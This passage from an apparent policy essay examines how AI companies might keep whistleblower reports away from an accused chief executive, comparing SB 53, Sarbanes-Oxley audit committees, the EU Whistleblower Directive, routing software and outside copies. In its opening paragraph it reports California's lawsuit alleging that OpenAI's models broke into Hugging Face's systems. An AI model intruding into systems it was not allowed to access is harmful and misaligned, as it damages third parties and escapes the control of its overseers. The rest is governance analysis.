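California has acted against AI companies on other grounds. In late September Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, and the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invited anyone with information to contact the office. He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of unsafe testing, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, after OpenAI's models broke into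 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The article mentions no whistleblower, but the case makes reporting outside the company a more credible option because it shows that the office will take on a leading developer.

Outsiders have also tried to enforce SB 53's transparency rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Outsiders can find a missing document by checking a company's website, but they have no similar way to notice that a general counsel forwarded a whistleblower's email to the officer it accuses.

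Private retaliation cases are harder to count because many employers require arbitration, which is usually confidential. California has a law against making employees give up their right to go to court, but the Department of Industrial Relations notes that an injunction stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing it against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. An engineer who signed such an agreement might win her case without other employees hearing of it.

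From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These will be the first official figures, but they will exclude reports that employees made only inside their companies, so they cannot show how often companies gave such reports to the people accused in them.

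## Arrangements that keep the accused out more reliably

If a rule only excludes the accused leader, the company still has to decide who receives the report instead. Two older sets of rules specify who handles reports. US securities law makes a listed company's independent directors responsible for complaints about its accounts, and EU law requires companies to appoint an impartial person to follow up employees' reports.

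### Audit committees at listed companies

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit-committee procedure for complaints. The details are in Rule 10A-3, which eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* reproduces. A US exchange may not list a company's securities unless its audit committee meets these conditions:

- Every member is a director who takes no other fees from the company and is not affiliated with it.
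- The committee has procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and employees can complain anonymously.
- The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
- The company pays those advisers whatever the committee considers appropriate.

When the SEC, the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule in 2003, it said that managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices and that employees may fear reprisals. It also said that a committee and its advisers may be less willing to confront managers who control the advisers' pay. The SEC set no limit on what a committee can spend.

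These powers would help a committee investigate a chief executive, because he cannot refuse to fund the investigation. But Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) points out that neither the Act nor the rules specify what a committee must do with a complaint it receives. The SEC left the procedures to each committee because companies differ so much in size. A committee could probably comply with the rule even if its procedure let the general counsel open every complaint and decide which ones the directors see.

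The federal independence test is also fairly narrow. It treats a payment to a director's spouse or minor child as a payment to the director, but not a payment to a sibling. The exchanges' own rules can be stricter, but a director can meet any independence rule and still feel friendship or gratitude toward the accused.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long had to follow Rule 10A-3, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, has had to since it listed its shares in 2026. A newly listed company needs one independent member on its audit committee at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year. SpaceX may therefore keep a non-independent minority into 2027, but it would have to disclose this to shareholders. The rule makes no exception for companies with a controlling shareholder, but Elon Musk has enough votes to choose SpaceX's directors.

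The rule will apply to Anthropic when it lists its shares, which Parekh expected in November 2026. OpenAI already has an audit committee, but the rule will not apply to it until it lists shares or bonds.

The rule's greatest weakness here is that it covers accounting and auditing but not safety. Any employee can use the channel, since the SEC rejected a suggestion to limit it to finance staff, but the engineer's complaint about an omitted weapons test would fall outside it. A board could fix this by adding accusations about safety to the audit committee's written duties. The rule lets the committee hire the advisers it needs "to carry out its duties", so it could arguably hire and pay advisers for the new work too. This is probably the cheapest reform available to a listed company, because the committee, the hotline and the funding already exist.

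### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to pass laws that protect people who report breaches of EU law. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, tell the reporter within a further three months what they have done or plan to do, and keep unauthorized staff from seeing the report.

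The Directive has no carve-out for accused leaders, but its confidentiality rule may protect the reporter better than California's carve-out does. Unless she consents, only authorized staff may learn her identity or anything from which someone could deduce it, as OpenAI's European appendix also promises. In the engineer's case, only 12 people knew about the omission, so someone could probably deduce her identity from the text of her report. A company that gave the report to the chief executive would then break the rule even if it had removed her name. For the same reason, the rule could also cover interview notes and draft findings, which Connecticut's ban does not mention.

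A company could try to avoid this by authorizing the chief executive to receive reports. That would be hard to defend when he is the accused, because the person who follows up a report must be impartial. It is less clear whether staff who work for him count as impartial. The Directive does not define the word, and its preamble accepts that a smaller company might give the job to its finance chief or legal officer. In its European appendix, OpenAI designates its Compliance team as the impartial function. An employee who accused OpenAI's chief executive could argue that the team is not impartial in that case. The Directive's text would support her argument better than SB 53, which calls for a "reasonable" process without defining the term.

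Member states must also provide penalties for breaching the reporter's confidentiality, and these can apply to individuals as well as companies. But the penalties may not deter many people. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, reports that sanctions in many countries are too weak or rarely applied, and that many authorities cannot fine employers directly. It also says the staff who handle internal reports lack specific protection against retaliation.

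AIWI says the Directive applies to OpenAI. It must also apply to the large Irish subsidiaries of Google and Meta. Whether it applies to Anthropic and SpaceX depends on how many people they employ in EU countries. It does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, because the United Kingdom has left the EU, and it would not normally cover an engineer employed by an American company in California.

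The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and the security of information systems. It does not list AI, but AIWI's *AI Companies* says it covers violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. A European colleague of the engineer would therefore need to connect the omitted test to a duty under EU law, because breaking SB 53 would not be enough. She might also be unable to report anonymously, since each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. NEIWA found that national practice ranges from fully accepting such reports to prohibiting them.

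A whistleblower could instead report directly to a public authority. The Directive protects people who do this without reporting internally first, and its preamble notes that an authority would be better placed to act when, for example, the person ultimately in charge is involved. NEIWA likewise warns that internal channels may be unsuitable when a report implicates management.

### Sending the report to someone else

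A company can name a different recipient without waiting for a law, and could start with the hotline's software. The web form would ask whether the report concerns any senior leader, and the vendor's system would remove that person, and everyone who works for them, from the list of people it alerts. Because this would happen before any employee reads the report, it would not depend on an employee noticing the conflict or having the courage to withhold the report.

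If a report accused the chief executive, the software would remove the entire staff from the list of recipients, so it needs a recipient outside the company's management. It would also miss an accusation if the reporter ticked no box and wrote "leadership approved this". If she named the accused only in a later message, the software could not recall her first one. Whoever administers the system could also restore a removed name to the list without anyone noticing, so the vendor should record every change and send the record to the independent directors.

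The obvious recipient is an independent director whom the board appoints in advance to receive every accusation against an officer or fellow director. Like a standing committee, the appointment does not reveal that anyone has made an accusation. The board should name a deputy in case a report accuses that director, and both should receive every report so that neither can ignore one without the other noticing. Both also need email accounts that the company's security staff do not run.

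However, a part-time director may not understand a biological-weapons test and cannot copy a mailbox without help. The director may also be the chief executive's friend. At SpaceX, the arrangement would offer little protection because Musk can replace the director.

Letting the reporter choose among several recipients, as Anthropic does, lets employees use what they know about who is close to whom. An engineer who has watched one director defend the chief executive at every company meeting can pick another. But she may know nothing about the directors, so the list should include at least one person whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. When reporters can choose, three employees may also report the same order to three different leaders, and each report may look like an isolated complaint unless someone compares them.

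### Protecting the investigation

The recipient will usually need a law firm. The independent directors can hire one in advance for a fixed monthly fee, so that no request for money or unusual invoice alerts the chief executive to an investigation. They should be able to hire technical experts on the same terms. The law firm should do no other work for the company, because a firm that hopes to handle the next share sale has a reason to please the chief executive.

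Using lawyers can also hurt the reporter. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. If the company dismisses the engineer and she sues, it might use that privilege to withhold the interview notes that would show what the chief executive knew. The committee could reduce this risk by having the firm record basic facts, such as who received the report and when, in a separate log that it agrees to disclose.

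The company's own staff will still do some of the work, and a chief executive who can dismiss the head of compliance has power over all of them. A company can require the independent directors' consent before it dismisses the head of compliance. The rule should also cover pay, budget and changes to duties, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of compliance could otherwise move half the team to another department. The chief executive should have no vote on these decisions.

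This protection covers only one person. The security engineer who copies the mailbox and the analyst who reads it would still work under the chief executive without it. Requiring consent for every dismissal in compliance and security would be impractical, but the directors could review the dismissal of anyone who had worked on an accusation against a leader in the previous year.

### Hiding the reporter and the investigation

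A company can forbid everyone, including directors, to try to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI dropped a narrower rule of this kind in 2026. The ban is much stronger if the company also logs searches, requires anyone who looks up who has opened a file to enter a reason, and has someone outside the security department review the entries. Barclays' rule did not stop Jes Staley from trying to identify a reporter, but a log of his search would have given the board a record of the attempt.

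The ban should also cover training records. AIWI reports that, according to at least one former insider at an AI company, managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If an engineer takes that training a week before a report arrives, her manager has reason to suspect that she filed it.

A log cannot record what the chief executive remembers from a meeting or types into a language model on his own phone. The ban also needs an exception for real threats, and an independent director should decide when the exception applies.

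Routine reviews can hide an investigation of a particular person. Suppose security staff copy an officer's mailbox in one quarter out of four, chosen at random, and also whenever someone accuses him, which happens in one quarter out of 50. If he discovers that they have copied it this quarter, the probability that someone has accused him is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25), or about 8 percent. If they made random copies in only one quarter out of 20, the probability would be about 29 percent, and if they made none, it would be 100 percent.

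These figures are invented, but they show that the reviews have to be frequent to be useful. Frequent copying of executives' mail is intrusive, and the copies would be valuable to a thief. A company could encrypt the copies and require the independent directors' approval before anyone reads them.

A better routine for the engineer's case would be for an outside reviewer to compare every published safety report with the original test results within a month of each release. The reviewer could then find the missing weapons test without anyone having reported it. The chief executive would have another explanation for how the directors found out, and the engineer might not need to file a report at all. This only works if the reviewer gets the results directly from the testing system, because management could leave the test out of a folder it prepared.

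### Keeping a copy outside the company

An outside body could hold a dated copy of each report that the company cannot alter or delete. If the company did not confirm within, say, two weeks that the independent directors had read the report, the body would send them its copy. The directors would then read the engineer's own words even if a compliance officer had relabeled the accusation as a policy disagreement.

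The EU Whistleblower Directive contains parts of this arrangement. Companies must keep a record of every report, and they may have a third party run the channel under the same confidentiality rules. If a report reaches the wrong person at a public authority, that person must forward it "without modification" to the staff who handle reports. The Directive does not place this forwarding duty on companies.

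If the engineer's report contains details of a weapons test that should not leave the company, the outside body could hold only a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the text. If anyone changed a word of the report, the code would no longer match, which would prove tampering. One of the independent directors would still need to keep the full text, because the fingerprint could not restore a deleted report.

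Some AI employees have also asked for an outside recipient. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories called for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which staff could raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that staff should use this process before disclosing confidential information to the public.

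The proposal improves on SB 53's channel by covering former employees and risks that no law yet regulates. The word "verifiably" suggests that employees should be able to check that a system protects their identity, whereas they have to take OpenAI's statement about metadata on trust. But the letter does not explain how such a system would work. It also does not exclude an accused director, so a report to "the board" about the chief executive would reach him if he had a seat. It is unclear whether every report would go to all three recipients or the employee would choose one. Sending it to all three would better protect the employee against a board that does nothing, but it would make a leak more likely.

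No organization clearly fills the independent role yet. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets AI employees put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. It could help the engineer decide whether the omission is serious, but it does not deliver reports to boards. The outside evaluators and auditors that AI companies promised in September 2026 would be well placed to understand her report, but a contract to test models or audit controls does not automatically let them accept accusations from staff or protect the people who make them. Unless a company publishes terms that provide both the permission and the protection, an employee cannot assume that an evaluator is a confidential channel.

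### How the arrangements compare

The table sets each arrangement against the chief executive's four advantages.

| Arrangement | His seat on the board | His power over staff | His ability to guess the reporter | His influence over directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that routes around him | Helps if it also controls board copies | Helps when the report arrives | Hides the wording only | No effect |
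| Pre-appointed independent director | Helps | Helps, but staff still collect evidence | Hides the wording only | Depends on the director |
| Outside lawyers whom a committee pays | Helps keep their advice from him | Helps | Little effect | Gives directors another source of facts |
| Directors' consent to dismiss the head of compliance | No effect | Helps one person | No effect | No effect |
| Reporter's choice of recipient | Helps if an independent director is listed | Helps if the list goes beyond executives | Little effect | Lets her avoid his friends |
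| Logged ban on identifying reporters | No effect | Discourages improper searches | Helps against searches, not memory | No effect |
| Routine document reviews | No effect | Hide a targeted request | Offer him another explanation | No effect |
| Copy at an outside body | He cannot erase it | Exposes relabelling | No effect | Makes it harder for directors to ignore |

A company starting with two of these arrangements should choose the pre-appointed director and the outside lawyers, so that the people who read and investigate the report do not work for the chief executive. The outside copy should come next, because it is the only arrangement that still works if the director is loyal to the chief executive. If the chief executive controls the shareholder vote, the outside copy might deserve to come first, with a public authority as the final recipient.

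### Objections to withholding a report

Withholding a report from the chief executive could be dangerous if he is the person who can stop the harm. Suppose the engineer reports that someone is copying an unreleased model's weights to an outside server. The report also says that the chief executive rejected the security measure that would have prevented this and told the board the measure was in place. He may need to shut down a data centre that night to stop the copying, and the theft will continue if the handling staff withhold the whole report because it accuses him.

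This objection is much weaker when the accused already knows about the danger. In the case of the omitted weapons test, he saw the failed result before he gave the order, so he would learn from the report only that someone had complained.

The accused also deserves a chance to answer. He may have a document that explains everything, and an investigator who never speaks to him may reach the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's directors kept their plans from Sam Altman in 2023 and left some of the accusations against him unchecked. The EU Directive requires member states to ensure that accused people enjoy the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see their file. It also strictly protects the reporter's identity, and a company can respect both. Fairness requires that the accused hear the allegations before anyone decides against him, but investigators can copy his messages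 first and need never tell him who reported him.

However, an indefinite delay in telling the accused about the allegations would be unfair. The independent directors could set a 30-day deadline and record their reasons each time they extend it.

A reporter could also abuse the rule by naming a leader just to exclude him. A vice-president who opposes a product might add one sentence accusing the chief executive of "concealing the risks", so that the other directors hear only her side. SB 53 makes this easy because an allegation is enough to exclude the accused. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false reports, and the EU requires penalties for them, but neither measure deters a reporter the company cannot identify.

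The harm is usually modest. The chief executive loses access to one document for a few weeks and keeps all his powers, and the directors will presumably want his answer before they act. A quick check by the outside lawyers would limit the harm further. They would ask only whether the report states a fact that, if true, would connect him to wrongdoing. "He told us to delete the result" would pass, but "he has created a culture of secrecy" would not. If the report failed, the lawyers could ask the reporter for more detail before sending it to the chief executive. They would have to be more careful under Connecticut's law, because its ban covers any report that accuses him of wrongdoing, however thin the accusation.

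### Splitting the report

All three objections are easier to meet if the company separates the danger from the accusation. It could handle the report about the stolen weights like this:

1. The outside lawyers read the whole report and, with a technical expert, write a short warning in their own words: "Unusual transfers are leaving this storage system. Disconnect it now."
2. The warning goes immediately to everyone who can act on it, including the chief executive if necessary.
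3. The lawyers have his messages and the security department's records copied.
4. They put the accusation to him and hear his answer before they report their findings to the independent directors.
5. They continue to withhold the reporter's identity and any wording that could reveal it.

The split works well here because the warning could have come from an automatic alarm or from anyone in the security department. The chief executive learns what he needs to know to stop the theft, but very little about who accused him.

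Staff who work for the accused should not be the ones who split the report. They could put a damaging fact in the part the accused receives, or reduce the accusation to a footnote. The independent directors should always receive the original, undivided report.

Connecticut's ban on sharing any part of a report with the accused has no exception for emergencies, so a warning that repeats passages from the report might violate it. A warning that describes only the danger, in new words, is probably lawful. Legislators could remove the doubt by expressly allowing such warnings.

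The split works less well for the omitted weapons test. Suppose 40 people knew that the model had failed, but only 12 knew that the company had left the result out of the published report. A warning that mentions only the model's behaviour could have come from any of the 40, which lowers the probability the chief executive would assign to the engineer being the source from 35 to 13 percent. But he knows what he ordered, so he may guess that the warning came with an accusation.

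The independent directors may also be unable to withdraw the model without involving him, because they would need a board decision and he is entitled to notice of a special meeting. If people could be hurt before the next regular meeting, the directors should have his messages copied within hours and then call the special meeting. The notice will alert him that something is wrong, but the secrecy that protects the reporter and the evidence is not worth leaving a dangerous model in use.
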